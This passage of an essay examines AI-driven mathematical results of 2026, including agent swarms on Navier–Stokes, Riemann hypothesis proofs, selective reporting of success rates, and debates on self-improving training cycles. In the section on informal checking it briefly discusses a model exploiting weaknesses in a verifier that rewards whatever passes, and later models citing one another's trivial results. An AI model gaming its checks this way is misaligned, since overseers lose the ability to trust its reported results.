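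The agents also worked on easier problems, and nearly 100 of them proved in about 50 hours that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. The staff switched to a newer version of the model when it became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful insights from each group of agents and pass them to the others.

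A group of roughly 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent if split equally among 10,000 agents. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars.

GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The formal statement came almost unchanged from the *Formal Conjectures* collection, so the agents could not make the problem easier by misstating it.

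According to OpenAI, the staff's interventions contained no mathematical ideas. But the staff did decide where to direct an enormous amount of compute. A system working without people would have had to infer that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the most promising target.

#### The credit dispute

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been pursuing the same strategy with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and on 15 August they proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They released the result on 7 September, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement and earlier than they had planned, because word of their progress had reached OpenAI. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) also traces this work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

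Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had adopted his and Alpöge's approach. He told OpenAI's staff that the two of them had been putting all their drafts into Codex, and asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. Willison (2026) quotes him in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* as saying he got no answer. According to Live Science, he also found it suspicious that OpenAI had solved the version with an outside force, since "almost nobody else I know of was working on it".

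OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says nobody accessed user data to solve the problem, though it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. That period includes the August breakthrough, so if OpenAI is right, only earlier drafts could have helped.

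Neither the choice of problem nor the method proves copying. The official problem allows a solution with a smooth force, and OpenAI tried every version of it. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said OpenAI's Euler proof used entirely different means from the pair's, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. Both teams could have taken that method from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. An independent audit of the training data would be better evidence than comparing the proofs.

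It matters whether the unpublished drafts helped the model, because they are new human data, which a scale-free gain has to do without. If they did not help, the system used older human research and a great deal of compute, which is compatible with a scale-free gain. Even then, the rumour provided new information from outside, that such problems might now be within reach. This affected what OpenAI tried but did not reveal a method.

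The dispute could also affect the supply of human ideas. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) asks whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools for unpublished discoveries. If they decide they can't, developers will lose one source of new data.

#### The stronger result in November

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. They again used AI heavily and included a Lean version. The proof takes a different approach. It numerically builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this one of the expected approaches to the result. So in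 both cases, AI completed a programme that people had already outlined.

### The matrix multiplication exponent

The work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices with the method taught in school grows as n³, so the exponent ω is at most 3. Strassen's method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it to smaller and smaller blocks lowers the upper bound on ω to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By the summer of 2026 the bound was about 2.371.

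In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4, which lowered the best known exponent by 0.121. That is about 750 times the reduction of 0.000162 that AlphaEvolve and a conventional optimiser had achieved a few months earlier. For matrices with a million rows, n^2.371 is about five times n^2.25. This comparison ignores constant factors, which can make such methods slower than simpler ones at any size that a computer can handle.

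The second half of the result, proved in November, is that no method can do better. A search for faster methods could not have established this, because the lower bound has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. The result surprised many researchers, who had expected ω to be 2.

Outside researchers checked the October method by proving it again for themselves. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean in November, as Maier reported.

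The October proof made it easier to choose a target for the November one. Before October, the true exponent could have been anywhere from 2 to 2.371, so anyone trying to prove a lower bound had to guess which value to try. The October proof's method made 9/4 an obvious candidate. AlphaEvolve's improvement on Nikodym sets had also depended on a hint about what size of saving to look for, but people supplied that hint, whereas here an earlier AI result could provide it.

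People defined the exponent and developed much of the theory of fast multiplication. They did this before the search began, so their work does not count as new data under the test for scale-free gains.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These points all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is ½.

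An OpenAI model made the first large advance in October by proving that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also excludes real parts below 1/8. The number of primes up to x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For x = 10²⁴, these bounds are roughly 10²¹ and 10¹². *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the number theorist Frank Calegari said nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the hypothesis itself.

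Six weeks later, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he began in an easier setting and steered the search towards a setting where two ideas might combine. He also says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. From a very early look, Tao thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with other fields.

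The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take 197 days. At 10 to 20 tokens a line, writing it out once would take between 170 million and 340 million tokens, not counting failed attempts.

Checking a proof by computer was much faster than reading one. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that by the next day, independent mathematicians had verified every step with several different proof checkers. Using several protects against a bug in any one of them. Mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier.

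Nobody yet has a readable explanation of why Alpöge's proof works. His attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

This result is weaker evidence for progress without people than the length of the proof might suggest, because Alpöge, an expert, chose the direction of the search. It doesn't show whether Claude could have found that direction alone. But it is strong evidence that a formal checker can remain useful when proofs are far too long for people to referee.

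### Success rates and selective reporting

The number of solved problems a developer announces doesn't show how often its system succeeds unless the developer also reports how many problems it tried. Ten announced solutions could come from a system that solved all ten problems it tried, or from one that tried 1,000 problems of similar difficulty and solved 1% of them.

Leaving out failures also makes each success look cheaper than it was. If an attempt costs c on average and a fraction p of attempts succeed, each success costs c/p. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions for its ten advances in August would cost about $2,000, or $200 per result. But Alberto Romero reports that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had also tried other major problems without success. If OpenAI had also spent $200 on each of 90 failures, each of the ten successes would have cost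 $2,000.

Selective reporting does not make a valid proof any less valid, but it matters when people use a list of successes to predict how likely the next attempt is to succeed, or what it will cost.

#### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's release of 6 October is unusually informative because it includes the number of problems attempted. The company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published 722 papers on 372 of them. It counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues report that 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

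| Effort | Problems attempted | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think, 2025 Olympiad | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Aletheia, open Erdős problems solved autonomously | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| OpenAI in October, any published result | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| OpenAI in October, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI in October, complete Lean proofs | about 4,000 | about 156 | 4% |

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 million to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

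If the failed attempts also averaged three hours, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computation for each problem on which it reported a result, and about 51 hours for each full solution. That would still be very little computation for research mathematics. But the average is a poor guide to the hardest problems, because the advance on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and the method for multiplying matrices may not have either.

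The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. The October results included 90 (18%) of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. That is twice the overall rate, so importance on that ranking is not a good measure of difficulty. Easy counterexamples made up only 21% of the results.

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so the number of complete Lean proofs could not yet be treated as the number of solved conjectures. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have little evidence about how much humans helped with the rest.

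#### Better tests

First Proof, the expert-reviewed test on research problems, avoids much of the selection problem by fixing the questions in advance. A developer can still choose which attempts to submit, so a full account would also include how many candidates the system produced and how the developer's staff or checker chose among them.

According to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes account, its agents used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems they tried, including those they failed to solve, and 43% of those tokens went to Navier–Stokes. Staff moved agents away from the other Millennium problems partway through, so the failures there are only weak evidence that those problems were out of reach.

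### Which claims about repeated gains the results support

These results fit the claim that more compute keeps helping, but they don't isolate its effect. OpenAI tried major problems in August without success, then solved Navier–Stokes in September with far more search and a much more capable model, which it upgraded during the run. Aletheia's developers made a cleaner comparison, finding that more inference compute improved a fixed model's accuracy until it levelled off, and that a better model reached the same accuracy with a hundredth of the compute.

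The results so far provide little basis for measuring a steady rate of improvement. Aletheia fully solved 0.6% of the open problems it tried and OpenAI's October model solved about 6%, but the two systems tried different lists. A better test would give successive models the same list and the same amount of compute. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI reported no result in October would be a good start. They are harder on average than the original 4,000, so a lower success rate on them would not show that progress had slowed.

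The pace surprised forecasters. Williams reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. An unexpectedly early success is a reason to expect faster progress than previously forecast, but it doesn't show that progress is accelerating.

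AI systems have begun to build on one another's mathematics, which is evidence that their gains can compound. The prompts for the Navier–Stokes problem included the Euler result. In OpenAI's October release, four other papers cite the paper on the zeta function. Another paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depends on two other new results from the release.

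Such chains also pass on errors. If the two supporting results and the rest of the argument each had a 95% chance of being right, and their errors were independent, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance of being right. Lean can remove this risk if it checks the entire chain.

The gains compound only if earlier results also reduce the work needed for later ones or make them larger. The Euler proof took about 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof took up to 880,000, if all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. Navier–Stokes is a harder problem, and it might have taken far longer without the Euler result, so these figures don't rule out compounding. A direct test would be to give two groups of agents the same problem and equal compute, but supply the earlier result to only one group.

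For gains to compound in the model itself, training on the new proofs would also have to make the next model better at finding others. OpenAI was training its model while the agents worked, but it does not say in its account whether it trained on their proofs.

A proof that nobody understands may also be of limited use in proving other theorems. Five days before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Once Lean has verified a theorem, later proofs can cite it in one line, however long its own proof is. But mathematicians often value a famous problem for the methods people invent to solve it, and those methods can't be reused until a person or another AI system has extracted them from the 17 million lines.

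## How the cycle compares with human mathematicians

Mathematicians have long done something close to the training cycle. They propose statements and proofs, check them without an outside source of answers, and teach the results to students, who build on them. The argument is that if proposing and checking were enough for people to make progress, they should be enough for a machine that can do both.

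Generations of mathematicians have gone beyond the material they learned from, so the analogy is a good reply to anyone who thinks a learner never can. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora questions that belief and the belief that Gödel's theorem or NP-completeness rules out a superhuman machine. Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some statements undecided. But a person who works from the same axioms can't decide those statements either. NP-completeness suggests that no method finds short proofs quickly in every case, and people don't have such a method either.

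According to Markus' Academy's *Parrots No More* (2025), Arora also thinks that language models learn to combine abstract skills in new ways and that human data need not be the gold standard. A model with 1,000 skills could choose five of them in about 8 trillion ways, so most combinations can't have appeared in its training text. In a later lecture, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* (2026), Arora still treated self-improvement as a hypothesis with important hurdles. One is the "cognitive well", a local optimum in a model's reasoning that it may fail to escape.

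Opinion has moved toward Arora's view. In May 2026, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Castelvecchi (2026) that a year earlier people had thought some fundamental obstruction might stop language models from ever going beyond their training data.

But mathematicians do more than propose and check. They also decide what is worth proving, invent definitions, keep a problem in mind for years and rely on colleagues who think differently. The analogy holds only if the cycle includes these things or can make progress without them.

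### Whether informal checking is enough

Hilton thought that superhuman training would probably need formal proofs. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in a comment on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, arguing that people have historically got better at proving things mostly by checking informal proofs. Greenblatt saw no strong reason why models couldn't do the same. The models' checking would have to improve along with their proofs. Greenblatt also guessed that informal checking, rather than formalisation, led to the gold-medal results at the 2025 Olympiad.

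Hilton agreed with the guess but said that machine learning is by default less robust than people. He added that AI was already better than most mathematicians at using formal proof systems, so he expected formalisation to come naturally as models used more tools. He said he wasn't confident of this.

Hilton's point about robustness is the most important one, and training makes the problem worse. A human referee reads a modest number of papers, mostly by people who are trying to be right. A verifier in a training cycle may judge millions of proofs from a model that is rewarded for whatever passes, so training will find and reinforce any weakness in the verifier. Human referees have never faced that kind of pressure, and they already struggle with a milder form. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that 12 or 13 papers mentioning the Hodge conjecture, a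 famous open problem, had appeared on a preprint server in two months. All but one were nonsense, probably written by language models. Litt used to spot nonsense in ten seconds, but now it takes him a few minutes.

Individual human proofs are also less reliable than the analogy suggests. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe them as often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions and dependent on what the community already understands. Mathematics remains reliable partly because people reuse results, which can expose errors. Suppose each later use of a false lemma has a 5% chance of exposing the error. The chance that the error goes unnoticed is 86% after three uses, but only 0.6% after 100. A cycle that trains on each proof once and never builds on it has no such way to find errors.

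So the human record shows that informal checking can work within a community that keeps using its results, which is a weaker conclusion than Greenblatt needs. The question has become less urgent in mathematics because formalisation has turned out to be practical even for long human proofs. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) describes the 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Masullo wrote without AI. About 90 people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. The mathematician Yates points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that checking a major proof usually takes months.

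### Deductive closure

In the live discussion before Demski and Tsvi's written debate, an attendee called TJ proposed the term "deductive closure" of human knowledge for every conclusion that follows from some combination of what people already know. This would be the limit for a machine that only combined existing knowledge. Demski thought that a system near this limit would surpass all human experts at questions that need expertise but no new concepts.

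In logic the term is exact. The deductive closure of a set of axioms T is

{φ : T ⊢ φ},

the set of all statements φ that T proves. The closure of the standard axioms of mathematics already contains every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them. A program could list them all by trying every possible proof in order of length, but if each step had only ten options, a 100-step proof would be one of 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. What matters is therefore how much of the closure a search can reach with the compute available. A good definition can bring a distant theorem within reach, so even in formal mathematics, where everything is deduction, a lack of new concepts could stop a machine early.

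Demski suggested that models could also go beyond deduction. In one experiment, a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. A system that generalized from examples in this way, deduced the consequences, and then looked for patterns in the results might approach what Demski called the "inductive closure". Tsvi thought the experiment only showed a model attaching a label to a concept it already had.

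#### Originary ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks current models lack the ability to gain ideas "originarily", which means working them out instead of copying them. The idea needn't be new to the world, so someone who reinvents an old theorem without having seen it has had an originary idea. In Benson-Tilsen's example, children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then learn the word for it, while a language model gets both from text.

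Tsvi says that "the discovery process isn't trained" and thinks more text would not help. Even the few mathematicians who wrote about how they worked, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, couldn't record the many small ideas that a person tries and drops within seconds, often without noticing.

The cycle does train a discovery process, but perhaps not the right one. A model that practises on stated problems gets better at solving them, whereas most of Tsvi's examples involve forming concepts before there is a problem to solve.

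#### What the results since 2025 answer

In 2025, Demski worried that models might not get close to the deductive closure. Models could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook does, but they made basic mistakes when a question departed from the usual examples. The proofs of 2026 have removed that worry for a large part of mathematics. Litt had predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem autonomously within ten years, and he put the chance of anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time at about 15%. The 2026 proofs have made those forecasts out of date too.

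They do less to answer Tsvi. In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* argued that none of the AI results up to then had required an extensive new theory. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture used ideas from algebraic number theory. An expert in that subject who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but most mathematicians believed the conjecture, and no such expert had a reason to try. The essay still counts choosing the right direction and recognising the connection as creative. This is hard to deny, but it is creativity within the deductive closure.

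The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Tao's early impression was that it draws on the full power of theories that people had already built. McBurnett reports that Alpöge says the lesson is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If so, Alpöge and Claude reached the theorem without the concepts that would have made it easy, which supports the idea that enough search can sometimes replace a missing concept, at least when an expert guides it.

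Litt named some signs that would have changed his mind about AI's research ability: an interesting new definition, a conjectured new phenomenon, the beginnings of a theory, or a recognisably new technique. These are better tests of Tsvi's objection than another famous proof would be. The best evidence would be mathematicians building on definitions from AI-written proofs for reasons unrelated to the original theorem. The Lean files of 2026 contain many definitions, but it is too early to know whether mathematicians will use any of them this way.

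### Byrnes's sealed data centre

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against the analogy with a thought experiment. Over thousands of years, billions of people invented language, science, technology and the whole modern economy without new training data from any outside source. Byrnes is very confident that billions of language models sealed in a data centre for thousands of years, with no human data or intervention, would produce nothing comparable.

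The comparison somewhat favors people, who had a physical world to experiment on, while the sealed models have only what their computers can simulate. Mathematics gives the models their best chance. Even with Lean and plenty of compute, though, they could still fail because they retained nothing they learned, could not form new concepts, or let their standards drift until they were producing junk. The training cycle helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

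#### Lasting learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless somebody stores notes and puts them in the prompt.

Byrnes argues in the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that notes are not enough. Imagine training a language model on text from which someone has removed all trace of linear algebra, the theory of matrices, and then putting a linear algebra textbook in its prompt. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. The argument runs as follows:

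1. A language model computes each new token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers.
2. Linear algebra is a stack of concepts. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices.
3. A model that has none of these concepts in its parameters must build the whole stack within one pass through the layers, and there are too few layers.
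4. Its parameters haven't changed when it computes the next token, so it must build the stack again from the beginning. Its own notes are just more pages of a textbook it can't read.

A person would take weeks to work through the same book, but by the end they would find the early chapters easy because their brain would have changed.

One commenter replied that written reasoning does get around the limit on layers. A model could work out a good explanation of a matrix, write it down, and then read it quickly at later steps. Training could teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. However, a token chosen from 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, while the layers that produced it work with thousands of numbers. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so neither side has a decisive result. The argument about layers is plausible for concepts that build on long chains of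 other concepts and are entirely absent from the training data. But the models of 2026 already know most of the concepts in mathematics, so the limit restricts them less than it would restrict a model that started from nothing.

The dispute matters less for the training cycle than it seems to. Byrnes says that a program which collects data and keeps retraining the model would be a separate case, because the learning would come from the program. The cycle of generating, checking and training is such a program, and it supplies the lasting learning that the sealed models lack, so Byrnes's argument about layers doesn't apply to it.

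But it supplies this slowly and at great expense. Litt's example is the mathematician Peter Scholze's theory of "Gestalten", a new kind of space that no model had been trained on. A model can look up the paper, but Litt thinks it would need another round of training to become familiar with the new objects, and that costs far more than asking a person to study them. Faster methods are appearing. The company Sakana has trained networks that read a document and immediately produce a small set of changes to a language model's parameters. Byrnes doubts that this amounts to real continual learning.

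#### New concepts

The cycle only partly supplies new concepts. AlphaGo Zero formed useful ones without human examples, but Go requires fewer layers of concepts than mathematics does, and the vocabulary gap may be harder to close when later concepts depend on earlier ones.

A version of Byrnes's experiment could test this. Researchers would remove linear algebra from a model's pretraining text and from Lean's library, then run the cycle on problems about systems of equations. If the model began to define something like a matrix and prove general facts about it, the sealed data centre would look much more promising. If it only got faster at solving each system separately, that would be strong evidence for Tsvi and Byrnes's view. The hard part would be removing every trace of the subject from the training text.

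#### Standards that don't drift

Lean's standard for a valid proof stays the same however long the sealed models train, so they could not gradually come to accept invalid proofs. But Lean would not stop them from producing large numbers of valid but pointless theorems.

Fixing these problems separately may not be enough. Another attendee at the live debate, Mateusz, compared the discussion to whack-a-mole: Tsvi names a shortcoming, Demski proposes a remedy, and nobody has reason to think the list of shortcomings is complete. Demski answered that AI developers can keep trying remedies, because they lose only time and money when an attempt at a more capable system fails. That is a good reply to the question of whether AI will eventually overcome these shortcomings. But each new remedy is a human idea, so a long series of them would not be a scale-free gain.

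### How mathematicians choose problems

Mathematicians have avoided piling up pointless theorems for centuries, mostly without outside guidance. In *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, Gwern tries to explain how by comparing mathematics with speedrunning, the hobby of finishing video games as fast as possible. Speedrunners do deep, difficult analysis, and when they exhaust a game they invent a new constraint, such as completing *Super Mario 64* without jumping. Mathematicians also invent new puzzles when old ones run out, but mathematics keeps proving useful in other fields, while speedrunning never does.

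Gwern's explanation is that mathematicians select for reuse. A mathematical result is more valuable the more it shortens other proofs, just as a function in a programming language's standard library is more valuable the more it shortens other people's programs. A bug at one point in one game can't be reused in this way. Mathematicians whose theorems shorten many later proofs gain students and imitators, while those who work on unproductive topics have few successors. Over generations, the habits that get passed on become what mathematicians call taste.

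This selection works at several speeds. Individual mathematicians use their taste to drop an unpromising approach within months or years. Colleagues in other areas may not understand the details, but over a generation they notice whether anyone outside a school uses its results. Funders lose interest over decades or centuries, and a country may eventually replace its whole mathematical tradition, as Japan and China did when they adopted European higher education. Funders and governments know little about mathematics, but their slow selection keeps mathematicians from drifting permanently into niches that interest only the people working in them.

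The training cycle does not teach a model to find problems worth solving. Gwern compares a language model to a student who has done all the homework but no research, and whose textbooks had no exercises in finding such problems. AlphaZero learned to play Go at a superhuman level, but it did not learn to invent a variant of Go that anyone would want to play. A commenter on Hilton's essay said that some mathematicians find it harder to decide what to prove than to prove it.

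Gwern is nevertheless optimistic. He argues that taste can't be very complicated, because the feedback that shaped it is rare, noisy and sometimes centuries late, and because young mathematicians acquire enough of it to do important work. Models may therefore already have most of it, and a little fine-tuning could bring it out. This is plausible and would need only a small amount of human data. But nobody knows whether taste that evolved to suit human mathematicians would still work for a system that can write proofs of millions of lines. An idea that shortens a proof from 1,000 pages to ten is very useful to a person but may make little difference to such a system.

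A developer could instead try to reproduce the selection itself. Many models would propose definitions and theorems, and earn rewards when other models used their results to shorten proofs. This needs no new human data, but the models could learn to cite one another's trivial results. Human schools of mathematics do this too, but they eventually stop when outsiders lose interest. A sealed population of models has no such outside check, so its standard for what matters could drift even while every proof remained valid.

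### Attempts, examples and memory

Machines make far more attempts for each success than people seem to. Litt, who says mathematicians typically write one or two papers a year, expected the models of the time to solve some mildly interesting conjectures at something like "pass at 1 million", meaning at least one success in a million attempts. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. One person thinking three words a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 4,500 years to produce that much text. The comparison is very rough because much human thought isn't in words. Comparing the agents with one person is also unfair, since mathematicians have collectively spent a great many working years on the Millennium problems and rarely record their failures.

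Cost is easier to compare. Litt bet that AI would not be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics* by 2030, and the terms of the bet put the cost of such a paper by a human mathematician at about $100,000. The several million dollars that OpenAI spent on computing for Navier–Stokes would pay for a few dozen such papers. Most mathematicians would probably consider that a good price for a Millennium problem.

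People also learn more from each example. AlphaGo Zero's small version played 4.9 million games in three days, while a professional who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. Demski and Tsvi agree that language models need much more data than people do. Demski thinks this can change, because researchers in the BabyLM Challenge competition have trained models to the level of 2019's GPT-2 on about as much text as a person encounters. Tsvi replied that this is still much worse than a person.

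Slow learning is less of a handicap for scale-free gains when a system makes its own examples. Even if it needs 1,000 times as many as a human mathematician, making them takes compute but no human data. Slow learning matters when examples are scarce, as they are for a theory like Scholze's that exists in only a few papers.

Memory is a clearer difference between people and machines. Litt met one problem in 2016, failed to solve it, kept it in mind, and solved it in 2024, after other mathematicians supplied a missing ingredient in 2023. He describes learning a new mathematical object as making friends with it by working out examples and special cases until intuitions form. An agent could do part of what Litt did by keeping a file of unsolved problems and testing each new result against it, but it would have trouble with connections that take years of familiarity to notice. Web Directions'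 *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery* attributes a similar distinction to Tao, between "artificial cleverness", which proceeds by trial and error, and an intelligence whose understanding accumulates.

### A community of different minds

Litt doubts that any other mathematician, even those he considers much better than him, could prove exactly the theorems he proves, because people approach mathematics so differently. Some geometers, for example, can't form mental images. At the time of the interview, only three or four models were good at mathematics, and they tended to solve the same benchmark problems. Ten thousand copies of one model provide far more labour than a university department but possibly less variety. Giving the copies different instructions adds some variety, but they still share the same parameters and many of the same blind spots.

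Labour alone is still valuable. Litt says mathematicians specialise so narrowly that perhaps ten people understand the words in a typical problem, and many problems stay open because none of the ten has had time to think about them. Models also cover more fields than any person can. In an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, found it bizarre that systems with such good knowledge of every field made so few connections between them, but he saw the first signs of such connections. The unit-distance result was one of these.

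A community also turns first proofs into better ones. Tao calls this canonicalization, giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and considers it the most valuable part of the process, McBurnett reports. The Riemann proof has been a quick test of how much of this AI can do. Alpöge had said that his attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, but according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted that this was a joke and that the true length was 60,000. Within ten days of the announcement:

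- a team at Anthropic used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 300,000;
- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps it takes on trust;
- the company Axiom extended the method to further families of number fields, assuming three published theorems.

A proof 58 times shorter is easier for both models and people to learn from, and the extension shows that others could reuse the method before anyone fully understood it. AI did much of this work, but people decided it was worth doing and directed it. The cycle as developers now run it has no step for improving a proof that is already valid. A developer could add one by rewarding shorter proofs, as AlphaProof's designers did on a small scale.

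Some mathematicians think this understanding is the whole purpose of mathematics. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding, and calls theorems and proofs its residue. De Toffoli and Duede similarly want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and learn from. By that standard, a machine working alone could make no progress in mathematics, however many theorems it produced. This is a disagreement about what mathematics is for, and it doesn't settle whether the machine could keep proving theorems.

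### Inputs from physics

The analogy assumes that mathematicians received nothing from outside, which is only roughly true. People care about the Navier–Stokes equations because they describe real fluids. In Gwern's account, real-world uses are rare but essential, because they are what the outermost layers of selection act on. An old question about factoring large numbers turned out to determine whether a spy agency can read people's email, and discoveries like this persuade outsiders to keep funding the rest of mathematics.

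Mathematics has mostly taken problems and concepts from physics, and seldom answers. Under the test for new data, a concept that people formed by observing fluids still counts as new if the machine could not have computed it from what it had. A sealed model that has read the existing literature starts with all the concepts that physics has inspired so far, but it would get no more. If Gwern is right that the outer layers work over decades and centuries, sealed models could go on solving existing problems for a long time before anyone could tell that their work had diverged from the questions people would have asked next.

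## Fields where answers are slow or costly to check

A program can check a formal proof without contact with the outside world. In most other fields, checking an answer means growing cells, building a machine, treating patients or waiting to see whether a business makes money. The cycle of generating, checking and training can still use such results, but they arrive late and cost money. They also count as new data, so a gain that depends on them is not scale-free. Other checks depend on people's judgment, and people often disagree.

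### Feedback time

If checking a proof takes a minute and finding one takes no time, a system can complete 1,440 rounds a day, each building on the last. A system that needs a three-month experiment for each round can complete only four a year, so the first completes about 131,000 times as many.

Running experiments in parallel makes up for some of this. Take again a solution that needs five discoveries, where one try in ten succeeds for each. Suppose each try is now a three-month experiment, and nobody can design the experiments for one discovery before making the previous one.

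| Experiments at once | Expected time | Expected number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 years | 50 |
| 10 | 23 months | 77 |
| 44 | 15 months | 222 |
| 1,000 | 15 months | 5,000 |

Running ten experiments at once cuts the expected time to under two years and takes only about 50% more experiments in total. Running more than about 40 at once saves almost no further time, because the five discoveries still have to be made one after another. If the discoveries didn't depend on one another, a large enough laboratory could make all five in three months.

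Some answers take much longer to get. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which could take 60 years to identify. Even people who expect very rapid AI progress mostly accept that such experiments will cause delays.

Failure can also do harm. A commenter on *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* pointed out that a failed proof only means trying again, which is true of very few real-world tasks. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars. Like AlphaZero, the cars improved through repeated practice, but safety and practical limits slowed each round, so the process took decades, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in hours.

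### The case that real-world data is the limit

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that these delays will hold back AI in most fields, even after AI has automated AI research. Reed claims that models get good at what they can practise, and that practice needs a source of real problems. For most valuable work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Training on that is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Software is the main exception, because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. Making models learn more from each example would not solve the problem where no examples exist.

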